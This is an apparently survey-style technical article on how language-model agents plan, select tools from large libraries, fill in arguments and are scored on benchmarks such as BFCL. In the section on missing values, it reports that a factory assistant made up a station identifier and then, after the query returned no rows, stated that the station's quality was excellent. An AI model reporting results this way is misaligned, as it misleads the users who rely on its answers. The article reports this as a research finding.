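Runs also differ in length, because every ReAct run processes the whole transcript again. Let $F$ be the number of tokens in the fixed text (instructions, examples and question) and $r$ the number that each step adds. In a simplified version of the formulas that Xu, Peng and colleagues give, $k$ steps need these amounts of input:

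$$\text{ReAct: } kF + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,r \qquad\qquad \text{ReWOO: about } 2F + kr$$

With 1,000 tokens of fixed text and 200 per step, ReAct uses 19,000 input tokens over ten steps and ReWOO uses about 4,000. The difference in price can be smaller, because some providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored.

### Experiments on upfront and interleaved planning

*ReAct* (2022) tested interleaving written reasoning with actions on questions whose answers a model could look up in Wikipedia. The method beat acting without written reasoning and did about as well as step-by-step reasoning without any tool. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's gains in tasks such as those of AlfWorld, a simulated household, came from examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, not from the interleaving.

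Xu, Peng and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, using GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens. They report an accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but the six results in their table average to a gain of 2.6.

Otani and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2026. They gave four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, about 3,000 questions that require several look-ups in a database or in Wikipedia. Each model either planned all its calls at the start or chose one call at a time, with the same tools and examples and nearly identical instructions. Unlike ReWOO, the upfront planner was shown what had happened if a call failed, and it wrote a new plan for the remaining steps.

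Interleaved and upfront planning scored within four points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other three, interleaved planning won by 9.8 points with Qwen3-235B on Wikipedia questions, and upfront planning won by 15.4 and 17.2 points on two datasets with Gemini 3 Flash. Across all 20 combinations, interleaved planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as upfront planning.

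Gemini 3 Flash did badly at interleaved planning partly because it kept repeating itself. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated an identical call at least once in 45.5% of cases, compared with 5.9% when it planned upfront. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out a complete new plan pushes a model to change its approach, while choosing only the next call makes it easy to try the same thing again.

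The experiment used questions whose steps a model can foresee from the wording. Replanning started only when a call returned nothing, so a search that returned the wrong company would have gone unnoticed. Otani and colleagues expect interleaving to keep its advantage in exploratory tasks.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, looked at tasks that involve changing data as well as reading it. All their agents made calls in ReAct's manner, but some first wrote a plan. In one version the plan had no binding force, in another the agent received it as an instruction, and in a third a separate model run checked it for missing tools, bad arguments and unmet conditions before the agent started. They counted how many tasks each agent finished and in how many runs every call was valid. For GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from each of two benchmarks, the results were:

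| Agent | BFCL: finished | BFCL: every call valid | ToolSandbox: finished | ToolSandbox: every call valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct without a plan | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Plan not enforced | 78% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| Plan as instruction | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
| Checked plan as instruction | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

An unchecked plan helped GPT-5.4 finish tasks but led it to make more invalid calls. On BFCL, 106 of the 200 runs with such a plan contained at least one invalid call, and the agent corrected itself and finished the task in 88% of those. A score that counts only finished tasks would miss these errors, which matter when each call costs money.

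Checking plans no longer helped in a third benchmark, where agents handled airline and shop customers. GPT-5.4 finished the most tasks with an unchecked plan (51%), while plain ReAct had the most runs without an invalid call (95%). Rezaeian and colleagues think plans made in advance go out of date as customers reply and records change, but they didn't test this.

Together, the 2026 results favour planning upfront for look-ups with predictable steps, as long as the system can replan after a failure. When other people or changing data are involved, a plan still seems to help, but the agent must be able to depart from it.

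### Graph-based and hierarchical planners

Xu and colleagues describe a shift from ReAct's single sequence of steps to planners that use graphs. ToolNet, for example, records which tools tend to follow which others, so the model has fewer options to consider at each step. AutoTool uses similar records to choose the next tool without calling the model when the choice is predictable.

Hierarchical planners separate the broad plan from the individual calls. In HiPlan, an upper-level planner sets milestones and a lower-level one works out how to reach each. ADaPT starts without a hierarchy and breaks a step into smaller ones only after that step fails, which avoids detailed planning on easy tasks.

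### How plans go wrong

A plan can leave out a step, as GPT-4's plan for the gold question left out the arithmetic. In an example from Rezaeian and colleagues, an agent tried to remove a contact without looking up the contact's identifier. The tool rejected the call, and the agent looked up the identifier and tried again.

A plan can also contain the right steps in the wrong order. An agent might update a record before creating it, or use an identifier that an earlier step has made out of date. Checking only the format of each call won't catch these mistakes, because every call can be well formed. Most of the models that Otani and colleagues tested were more likely to make errors on longer chains and wider graphs, and interleaved planning did no better than upfront planning in most cases.

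In long tasks, the agent may lose sight of the original request while dealing with its latest problem, such as a search that keeps failing. HiPlan's milestones address this by keeping the larger goal separate from the details. Upfront planning also helps somewhat, because a new plan has to cover the steps all the way to the final answer.

Finally, a plan may rely on a tool that doesn't exist, and models don't reliably notice this. When Zeng and colleagues offered models only irrelevant tools, those from leading developers correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open models in 62.5%. Software can easily check each planned step against the list of tools, if the planner has one.

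## Tool selection: finding the right tool among many

When there are only a few tools, the developer can put every schema into the prompt and let the model pick one as it generates the call. As tools are added, their schemas take up more of the context window, and the model's choices usually get worse well before the schemas no longer fit.

In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, with a context window of a million tokens, had room for 774 tools from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud-computing company. Claude Opus 4.5, with a window of 200,000 tokens, had room for 125. A single Alibaba security product has more than 900 tools. On tools from ToolBench, a Qwen model picked the right one 92.4% of the time from a list of 15, but only 78.2% of the time from a list of 640. Long lists also slow models down. Another Qwen model took over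 100 seconds to choose among 120 tools and write the call.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* warns that Claude gets significantly worse at choosing the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50. The page estimates that connecting five common services, including GitHub and Slack, uses about 55,000 tokens before Claude does any work.

The number of tools matters partly because a longer list is more likely to contain near-duplicates. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) studied skills, which are longer packages of instructions that a model also chooses between, and found that accuracy fell mainly because some options were easy to confuse. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes lowered the share of problems solved. For example, a model can have to choose between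 two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. A limit of 30 to 50 tools is therefore only a rough guide.

### A retriever shortlists and the model chooses

Qu and colleagues describe the usual solution, in which a retriever shortlists a few tools and the model chooses among them. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, giving the model a shortlist of 15 tools instead of all 372 cut the average time from 55.7 to 6.2 seconds and token use by a factor of almost 24. But the model can't choose a tool the retriever left out unless the system allows another search.

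The standard method for retrievers that match words is BM25, which scores a description $d$ against a request $q$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\;\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ appears in the description, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for rarer words. $|d|$ is the description's length, $L$ is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. A shared rare word therefore adds a lot to the score, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long descriptions gain no advantage from length alone.

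Embedding retrieval compares texts by meaning. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever computes the tools' vectors in advance, then computes a vector for each new request and returns the tools whose vectors are closest to it.

Requests are often worded very differently from the descriptions of the tools they need, because a request usually states what a person wants and a description states what a program does. If a user asks "Do I need an umbrella in San Francisco?", the right tool may be the `get_weather` tool from the first example, whose description is "Current weather in one place". They share only the word "in", so BM25 has almost nothing to match. An embedding model may connect umbrellas with weather, but the mismatch still causes errors.

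### Scoring a shortlist

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of their next hike, get the forecast for that day and send it by email. The task needs three tools, and the retriever returns these five:

```
1  search_calendar    needed
2  create_event
3  get_forecast       needed
4  get_air_quality
5  list_holidays
```

The third tool, `send_email`, is missing from the shortlist. Qu and colleagues list three measures of shortlist quality, each averaged over many requests. One is Recall@K, the share of the needed tools that appear in the top $K$. Here the top five include two of the three needed tools, so Recall@5 is 2/3, or about 0.67.

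NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards putting needed tools near the top. Each needed tool at rank $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and dividing the total by the best possible total gives the score:

$$\text{NDCG@5}=\frac{\frac{1}{\log_2 2}+\frac{1}{\log_2 4}}{\frac{1}{\log_2 2}+\frac{1}{\log_2 3}+\frac{1}{\log_2 4}}=\frac{1.50}{2.13}=0.70$$

Completeness, or COMP@K, is 1 if the top $K$ contains every needed tool and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0 because the top $K$ has no tool for sending the email, so the assistant can't finish the task even though the other two scores look fairly good.

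### How well retrievers do

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested retrievers on 7,615 requests and a pool of about 43,000 tools merged from more than 30 datasets. The best embedding model reached an average NDCG@10 of 33.83 out of 100, and no system returned all the tools a request needed in its top ten more than 35% of the time. BM25 scored 22.32, ahead of several neural retrievers that do well on ordinary document search. The requests shared few words with the descriptions of the right tools, with an average overlap of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 in MS MARCO, a standard document-search test.

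These scores probably understate how good the retrievers are. The merged datasets contain tools that do the same job, but a retriever gets credit only for the tool named in the request's original dataset. Shi and colleagues argue that a good retriever should find the most suitable tool, not just an adequate one. That standard is fair when the tools differ, but less fair when they are interchangeable. The retrievers also date from 2024 or earlier.

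Missing tools reduced task completion. GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of one set of ToolBench tasks with a retrieved shortlist, 11.4 percentage points less than with the tools the benchmark's creators had chosen.

In 2026, Li and colleagues got much better results on a smaller, more uniform collection of 3,616 of Alibaba Cloud's own tools, where each request had one right tool. BM25 put the right tool in the top 15 for 67.7% of requests. The table compares three other retrievers, and its last column shows the second figure divided by the first.

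| Retriever | Right tool in top 15 | Model picks the right tool | Picked when it was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |
| General embeddings | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| General embeddings and BM25 | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |

Combining BM25 with embeddings works well here because BM25 matches the specialised names of cloud tools exactly, while embeddings match paraphrases. The system scores each tool by summing $1/(c + \text{rank})$ over the two rankings, where $c$ is a constant, so a tool near the top of either list scores well.

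The combined retriever missed the right tool on only 1.8% of requests, but the model then chose the wrong tool on another 16.6%. Better retrieval still improved the overall result. The embeddings trained on ToolBench were nearly perfect on ToolBench itself, but that training did not carry over to Alibaba's tools.

### Closing the gap between request and description

One remedy is to rewrite the request before searching. Xu and colleagues' Re-Invoke rewrites it from several perspectives. Some Alibaba Cloud users send little more than a resource identifier, which gives a retriever almost no meaning to work with. Li and colleagues used rules extracted automatically from domain knowledge to fill in such requests, and report that tool recommendation accuracy rose from 80.8% to 99.7%.

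A language model can also describe an imaginary tool that would answer the request, and the system can then search for real tools with similar descriptions. CRAFT and ToolDreamer work this way. For the umbrella question, the model might write "Returns the weather for a city", which shares the word "weather" with the real description. This adds a model run to each search.

Tool2Vec, introduced in *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Tool Representations in Vector Space* (Moon, Jha and colleagues, 2024), instead changes how tools are represented. It collects example requests for each tool, such as "What is Anna's email address?" for a tool that looks up addresses, and represents the tool by the average of their vectors. New requests are therefore compared with example requests. On the hardest part of ToolBench, Tool2Vec reached a Recall@3 of 75.2%, compared with 54.1% for the retriever that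 came with ToolBench. COLT, a retriever designed to return complete sets of tools, did slightly better at 76.6%. A new tool has no example requests, but Moon and colleagues show that a language model can write them.

Re-ranking uses a second, slower model to score the shortlist more carefully, and the results depend on which model is used. Shi and colleagues found that one general-purpose re-ranker lowered NDCG@10 from 33.83 to 28.92, while the best raised it only to 35.51. Moon and colleagues trained a small re-ranker on tool data to process all the candidates together. On a collection of Amazon Web Services tools, it raised Tool2Vec's Recall@3 from 55.4% to 69.1%. Training on tool data may explain the larger gain, though the two teams used different data.

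Retrievers can also use the way a marketplace organises its tools. RapidAPI, the source of ToolBench's tools, sorts them into a hierarchy. AnyTool has GPT-4 search this hierarchy, so the model can rule out a whole branch without reading every description in it. ToolRerank uses the hierarchy to reorder a shortlist, and treats tools included in the retriever's training differently from new ones. Moon and colleagues note that running a large model repeatedly can add several seconds to each search, which is too slow for many live applications.

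Shi and colleagues also added an instruction to each request describing the kind of tool to look for. This raised the best embedding model's NDCG@10 from 33.83 to 42.71 and BM25's from 22.32 to 36.46. But GPT-4o wrote most of the instructions with the right tools in view, so they may have contained words from the answer. BM25's large gain fits this explanation, since BM25 ranks by shared words. The experiment shows how much a good description of the missing tool would help, but a real system would have to write that description without knowing the right tools.

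### Letting the model search

In all these systems, software runs the search before the model chooses a tool. Xu and colleagues describe MCP-Zero, which lets the model ask for tools as it needs them. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer this as a product feature.

In Anthropic's version, the developer marks most tools as deferred, so Claude's context starts with the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer has not deferred. When Claude needs another tool, it searches with either an ordinary query for BM25 or a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). The search returns three to five tools and adds their full schemas to the context. Anthropic's kit for building agents turns this on by default. OpenAI's version can run on OpenAI's servers or in the developer's application. The second option suits cases where the available tools depend on the project or the customer.

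Both of Anthropic's search methods match words, so they can still miss a tool whose description is worded differently from the request. But the model now writes the query, and a capable model can turn a question about umbrellas into a search for "weather". It can also search again after a poor result, and search for one sub-task at a time instead of the whole request.

The evidence on accuracy comes from the developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that tool search raised accuracy on tasks with large tool libraries from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the later Opus 4.5, while cutting token use by 85%. In an OpenAI test reported by VentureBeat, which covered 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, tool search used 47% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed the same. Newer models may cope better with long tool lists, so the main benefit of searching would increasingly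 be lower token use.

### Choosing from the shortlist

A longer shortlist is more likely to include the right tool but gives the model more ways to go wrong. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measure this trade-off by comparing a retriever with random choice:

$$\text{BoR}=\log_2\frac{P_{\text{obs}}}{P_{\text{rand}}}$$

$P_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the shortlist contains the right tool, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ is how often a random list of the same length would. With 370 tools, a shortlist of 20 contained the right one 87.5% of the time, and a random list would do so 5.4% of the time (20/370), which gives a score of 4.0 bits. A shortlist of 50 contained the right tool 90.8% of the time, but a random list would do so 13.5% of the time, so the score fell to 2.7 bits. The score measures how selective a shortlist is, but it doesn't show which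 length is best for finishing tasks.

Repantis and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 shortlists of tools for 120 requests. When every list had five tools, Claude picked the right tool 87.1% of the time if it was listed. When the lists varied in length and averaged 2.2 tools, that figure rose to 93.1%. But the shorter lists left out the right tool more often, so Claude picked it in 71.7% of all cases, compared with 73.3% when it always saw five tools.

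With five tools shown, Claude picked the right one 94.9% of the time when the retriever had listed it first, but only 60.9% of the time when it was listed second to fifth. The second figure comes from just 23 requests, though a repeat with an embedding retriever showed the same pattern. Position may not be the cause of the gap. When the right tool is lower on the list, the retriever has scored other tools as closer to the request, and their descriptions may mislead the model too. Shuffling the lists would separate the two explanations.

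*BiasBusters* tests how models choose among several tools that do the same job. Some models kept choosing one provider, while others favoured tools listed earlier, and changing a tool's description shifted the choices. Since the tools were equivalent, none of these preferences reflected a better fit. A provider could therefore get more calls by rewording its description without improving its tool.

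Descriptions also leave out how well a tool works. In *TOOLMEM*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) had an agent keep notes on the strengths and weaknesses of similar tools, based on scored examples of their past output. A note might record that one image generator is better at rendering short text, such as a shop sign. With these notes, the agent chose the best tool 21 and 24 percentage points more often on two benchmarks covering text and image generators.

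### Memory of past tool sequences

Some systems keep a memory of which tools followed one another in successful trajectories. ToolNet, a graph-based planner, uses this memory to limit the tools the model sees at each step. H-EPM, a newer system, keeps every tool available but suggests two likely next ones. Hwang, Xuan and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use*, tested both with nine open models on two benchmarks of long, interactive tasks.

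ToolNet did significantly worse than having no memory in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. H-EPM scored higher than no memory in most combinations, but the gain was statistically significant in only four, and on one benchmark it needed 2.7 times as many model runs. Hwang and colleagues then changed parts of H-EPM to find where its gains came from. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B on ToolSandbox, the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

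| What the agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 |
| H-EPM's suggestions | 0.603 |
| Random tools as suggestions | 0.571 |
| H-EPM without suggestions | 0.602 |
| No memory, but an instruction to try the available tools before giving up | 0.594 |
| The correct next tool every time | 0.682 |
| Written advice drawn from past tasks | 0.620 |

Removing the suggestions made almost no difference, and the single instruction produced most of the gain. Hwang and colleagues conclude that H-EPM helped mainly by getting the agent to make more tool calls. They ran these variations on only three of the five models, but the overall pattern was similar for the other two.

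Even an agent that always received the correct next tool failed many tasks. Only 4% of these failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In the rest, the agent skipped a necessary call, made one too early or filled in the wrong arguments.

The written advice came from the same past trajectories, but it described what to do and what to avoid in a type of situation, such as looking up a holiday's date before using it. It significantly improved results in about half of the 18 combinations with almost no extra model runs, but it made one model, Ministral-3-8B, significantly worse on ToolSandbox.

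## Tool calling: filling in the arguments

Once a model has chosen a tool, it has to write a call that the tool can run and that does what the user wants. Suppose a user writes, "Email Anna the forecast for my next hike." The tool `send_email` needs an address and a message, and `get_forecast` needs a date and a place. The request contains none of these four values, so the model has to find them and write each one in the form the tool accepts.

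### What a correct call needs

A schema defines which calls a tool will accept, but few of those calls suit a given request. `get_forecast` might accept any town and any date in the form 2026-12-12, while Anna needs the forecast for one town on one date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use MCP servers, therefore separates errors of form from errors of meaning. Ordinary software can detect an error of form, such as a missing required argument, but a call with the wrong date follows the tool's rules and returns the wrong forecast.

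Every value also needs a legitimate source. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, accepts values that the user stated or an earlier tool returned, standard defaults, and anything that follows from these by simple arithmetic. It counts any other value as fabricated. If the tool changes data, a fabricated value counts against the agent even when the call succeeds, because the wrong value has reached the records.

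### When a value is missing

Sometimes the right move is not to call the tool yet. Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, write the task of filling in arguments as

$$f(q,t)\in\Theta_t\cup\{\bot\}$$

where $q$ is the request, $t$ is the tool, $\Theta_t$ is the set of arguments that its schema allows, and $\bot$ means no call. If the request doesn't give enough information for a required argument, the right output is $\bot$. The model can then look the value up with another tool or ask the user.

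Reverse Chain, a prompting method from 2023, turns this choice into a procedure that starts from the last tool and works backwards. For each argument, the model decides whether the request contains the value, another tool can supply it, or the user has to. For the hike, the result looks like this:

```
send_email
  to    <- find_contact(name="Anna")
  body  <- get_forecast
             date      <- search_calendar(query="hike")
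             location  <- search_calendar(query="hike")
```

Software can then run the innermost call first and work outwards. If the address book lists two people called Anna, the assistant should ask the user which one they mean, because no tool can determine this.

Models often guess when a request omits a value that a tool needs. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave four models released between 2022 and 2024 requests with one value deleted. The models filled in values that departed from the original task in 42% to 59% of cases, compared with 4% to 21% when the requests had distracting details added instead. They did better when another tool could find the value or the rest of the sentence implied it. For example, a request that mentions the Japanese language still implies the language code "ja".

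Newer models make up values too. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant, built on Qwen3-32B, that was asked about defects at the bonding station. The model invented a plausible identifier for the station, the database returned no rows, and the assistant reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 calls, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers. That rate comes from one model on one platform, but the bonding station example shows how a made-up argument can produce a confident wrong answer without any error message.

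### Four ways to write a call

In the simplest setup, the model writes a call as free text and software extracts it. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of very small models, uses software that removes formatting marks, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and tries to read it as JSON, the format of the weather call. This recovers a call even when the model surrounds it with explanation, but it fails if the model writes two separate calls, because the extracted text is then not a single JSON object.

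Commercial systems mostly use structured JSON, in the format that the model learned in training.

ToolkenGPT, a 2023 method, gives each tool its own token. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a vector for each new token. When the model predicts a tool's token, the system switches to a prompt with example calls of that tool, and the model fills in the arguments. The model can't misspell the tool's name, since the name is a single token, but it still writes the arguments as ordinary text.

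The fourth option is code. The hike request shows how this differs from JSON. With JSON, the model begins with two calls:

```json
{"name": "search_calendar", "input": {"query": "hike"}}
{"name": "find_contact", "input": {"name": "Anna"}}
```

These calls are parallel, because neither needs the other's result. After reading both results, the model calls `get_forecast`, and after reading the forecast it calls `send_email`. These later calls are sequential. With the closing reply, the request takes four model runs. In code, the model can write all four calls at once:

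```python
hike = search_calendar(query="hike")
anna = find_contact(name="Anna")
forecast = get_forecast(date=hike["date"],
                        location=hike["location"])
send_email(to=anna["email"], body=forecast)
```

This takes two runs, one to write the script and one to write the reply. Code also lets the model nest one call inside the arguments of another, as in `get_forecast(date=search_calendar(query="hike")["date"], ...)`. The outer call depends on the inner call's result, as it would if the calls were made in sequence, but the model writes it without seeing that result.

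Calling several tools from one script saves time but gives the model less chance to notice mistakes. If the calendar returns last year's hike, the script emails the wrong forecast before the model sees the result. To write the script, the model also needs to know what each tool returns, such as a field called `date`, but many schemas describe only the inputs.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, compared tool calls written as code with tool calls written as JSON on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the most widely used test of tool calling. Code did at least as well as JSON for 11 of 14 models, though many of the gains were smaller than the margin of error of four or five points. Two versions of GPT-5.6 had the largest gain, 10.6 points. Three older OpenAI models scored 20 to 27 points lower with code because they wrote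 line breaks in a form that crashed the scripts.

Their results on long chains need more caution. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 80.8% to 96.2% with code, but code scored higher for only six of the 14 models and lower for seven. The functions in the scripts also returned only their own arguments, so the model had to work out each intermediate value itself, which is possible for a sum but not for a date in someone's calendar. Code had its clearest advantage in large batches. Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop JSON calls when a task needed more than about 70 in parallel, while its scripts made all 100 calls.

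### What constrained decoding guarantees

Software can force a call to follow the schema while the model is writing it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure, constrained decoding. Before the model's next token, a program checks every token in the vocabulary and marks it 1 if the text could still become a valid call and 0 if not. The software then sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

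$$p'_j=\frac{m_j\,p_j}{\sum_k m_k\,p_k}$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$ and $m_j$ is the mark. The method needs no change to the weights or the prompt.

Suppose a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as its unit, and each word is one token. The model gives "C" a probability of 0.5, "fahrenheit" 0.3 and "celsius" 0.2. Constrained decoding forbids "C", so "fahrenheit" rises to 0.6 and "celsius" to 0.4. The most likely call is now valid but has the wrong unit, although the model's first choice had the right meaning. Real cases are rarely this unlucky, but they also arise because the schema contains no information about what the user wants.

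In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), every constrained call followed the schema, and the constraint fixed errors such as misspelled argument names. Some calls still failed because the model chose an allowed but wrong value or left out an optional argument that the request implied. The constraint must also allow the model to make no call. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) warns that a system that always calls a tool will send a legal question to a weather service.

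### Checking calls against a reference or by running them

A benchmark can check whether a call is correct by syntax-tree matching. A program converts the call into an abstract syntax tree, which holds the function's name, its arguments and their values without the punctuation, and compares the tree with a reference answer. Comparing the raw text would be too strict, because the same call can be written with different spaces or quotation marks. The matching rules depend on the type of the value, so lists, for example, must be in the right order (*Reasoning through Exploration*, 2025). If a task needs several calls, all of them must match.

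This check is fast and needs no working tool, but it can reject a good call. "San Francisco" and "San Francisco, CA" may produce the same forecast, but both pass the check only if the reference allows both. References can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that its developers had to correct calls and values in ConFETTI, a dataset of 506 conversations, because the errors were penalising correct calls.

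Execution checks run the call and examine the result, so two differently worded calls can both pass. But a call can run successfully and return something irrelevant. When Xu, Julius and colleagues built PluginEval, they checked whether each result answered the request, and the false positive rate rose from 0% to 78% when they removed that check. Execution checks also need a stable copy of the tool, and the copy must be safe to run if the tool sends messages or deletes files.

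BFCL combines these methods. According to *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), it checks single-turn tasks with syntax trees. In multi-turn tasks, it checks the model's responses and the state of a simulated system, such as a file system, after every turn. When no tool fits the task, any output without a call passes, so a model that produces nothing useful can score well on these tasks.

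### The state of the Berkeley leaderboard

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that the best models were already very good at single-turn calls, while memory and long tasks remained difficult. The weights in the current version, BFCL v4, reflect this. According to the online *bfcl guide*, agentic tasks such as web search and memory count for 40% of the score, multi-turn tasks for 30%, and curated single-turn tasks, single-turn tasks from real users, and tasks where no tool fits for 10% each. In some multi-turn tasks, the user leaves out a required value and the model should ask for it.

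Patel and colleagues' single-turn tasks therefore come from categories that make up only a fifth of the total score. Newer models were not clearly better on these tasks. With JSON calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 86.4% and the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 81.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, scored 72.2%. Scores also depend on the sample and the scoring method. GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% in Patel and colleagues' experiment but 68.6% when Xu, Julius and colleagues tested it on BFCL. A difference of a few points between two reports is therefore weak evidence that one model calls tools better than another.

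### Kinds of error and how often they occur

Researchers classify errors in slightly different ways, but their lists overlap heavily. Most of the seven error types from the ToolScan project, described in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), appear below. The rates come from *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 open models on 750 single-turn BFCL tasks. The examples use `get_forecast`.

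| Error | Example | Can constrained decoding prevent it? | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 13 December for a hike on the 12th | No | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Wrong type or format | "next Saturday" where the tool needs 2026-12-12 | Yes | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| Unnecessary call | A forecast for someone who asked what a cold front is | No | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Invented tool or argument name | `day` in place of `date` | Yes | 0.4% | 0.4% |
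| Missing required argument | A date without a place | Yes | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Unreadable call | No closing brace | Yes | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Unrequested restriction | Only the morning, when the user wanted the whole day | No | not counted | not counted |

For Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding could remove at most 4.8 of the 11.2 points of error, and fewer if some of the repaired calls had wrong values. The rate of type errors also depends on the test. Java and JavaScript make up 150 of the 750 tasks but account for 59 of Qwen3-8B's 84 errors. On another dataset of about 35,000 Python calls, only 0.03% of the model's calls had type errors, while 4.8% had wrong values.

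PluginEval tested larger models on 2,500 harder Chinese-language requests that need tools. The last column shows the share of requests with an argument error, among those where the model called every required tool.

| Model | Missed a required tool | Wrong date or time | Missing argument | Other wrong value | Any argument error, if all tools called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 25.8% |
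| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 5.4% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 9.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.3% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.7% | 27.6% |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest argument errors overall (17.1% of requests), but only because it often failed to call the tool at all. Dates and times caused the most trouble for every model, partly because the strict scoring counts a range of dates as wrong when the reference gives a single day. The overall rates also depend on the benchmark's difficulty. When it included more easy requests, argument errors fell from 17–21% of requests to 8–12%.

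Some weaknesses are specific to particular models. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), a set of puzzles that agents solve with tools, GPT-5 left out a required argument an average of 8.7 times per puzzle at one level of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.3 or fewer at every level.

A wrong value looks normal in the output but may still be detectable inside the model. Yeats and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether a call was wrong, and these worked on types of error that were absent from their training. But when set to catch 90% of wrong calls, they also flagged about 34% of the correct ones in 70-billion-parameter models and more than half in models with about 8 billion.

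### Error messages and retries

To correct a rejected call, a model needs an error message that identifies the problem and how to fix it. For example, "`location` is missing; give town and state" is more useful than "Bad request". Xiong and colleagues recommend redesigning error messages for this purpose and checking argument types before the tool runs.

The construction of PluginEval gives some evidence that feedback helps models correct their calls. Several models proposed calls, and failed calls were retried using the validation errors and execution results. The pass rate was 39.7% with up to three rounds and 11.1% without the repeated rounds. Some of that gain probably came from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

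Retries help much less with wrong values, because the tool accepts the call and returns an ordinary result. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) inserted mistakes into agents' work and found that most kinds of wrong argument lowered task success by more than 12%, while wrong tool choices lowered it by less than 8%. Agents often detected a wrong tool choice but relied on the result of a call with wrong arguments. Larger models handled empty arguments much better than smaller models did, but they were barely better at handling wrong values.

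Retrying can also do harm. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) notes that an unstable service may lead an agent to repeat a failed call endlessly, so systems need a limit on retries. If `send_email` times out after sending Anna a message, a retry sends her a second copy.

### Better documentation, checklists and training data

Models depend heavily on the documentation, even when it is wrong. When Xiong and colleagues changed the data types in tool descriptions, the four models they tested wrote values that violated the tools' real specifications in 20% to 24% of cases, compared with a few percent after most other changes. EasyTool rewrites long documentation as short instructions with examples. DRAFT tries the tools and revises their descriptions based on the results, as Xu and colleagues describe in their survey of long tasks. It can therefore correct descriptions that were wrong from the start or have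 gone out of date.

Another approach warns the model about common mistakes. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, wrote a general list of eight errors and generated a specific list for each tool, with examples of bad calls and how to fix them. The model sees the general list first and uses the specific one to revise its call. On 114 requests from the ToolAlpaca dataset, the scores for correct tool names and arguments, out of 100, were:

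| Prompt | Llama 3 8B: score | Llama 3 8B: input tokens | GPT-4 Turbo: score | GPT-4 Turbo: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 24.9 | 81,000 | 60.8 | 77,000 |
| General checklist | 52.4 | 107,000 | 60.7 | 103,000 |
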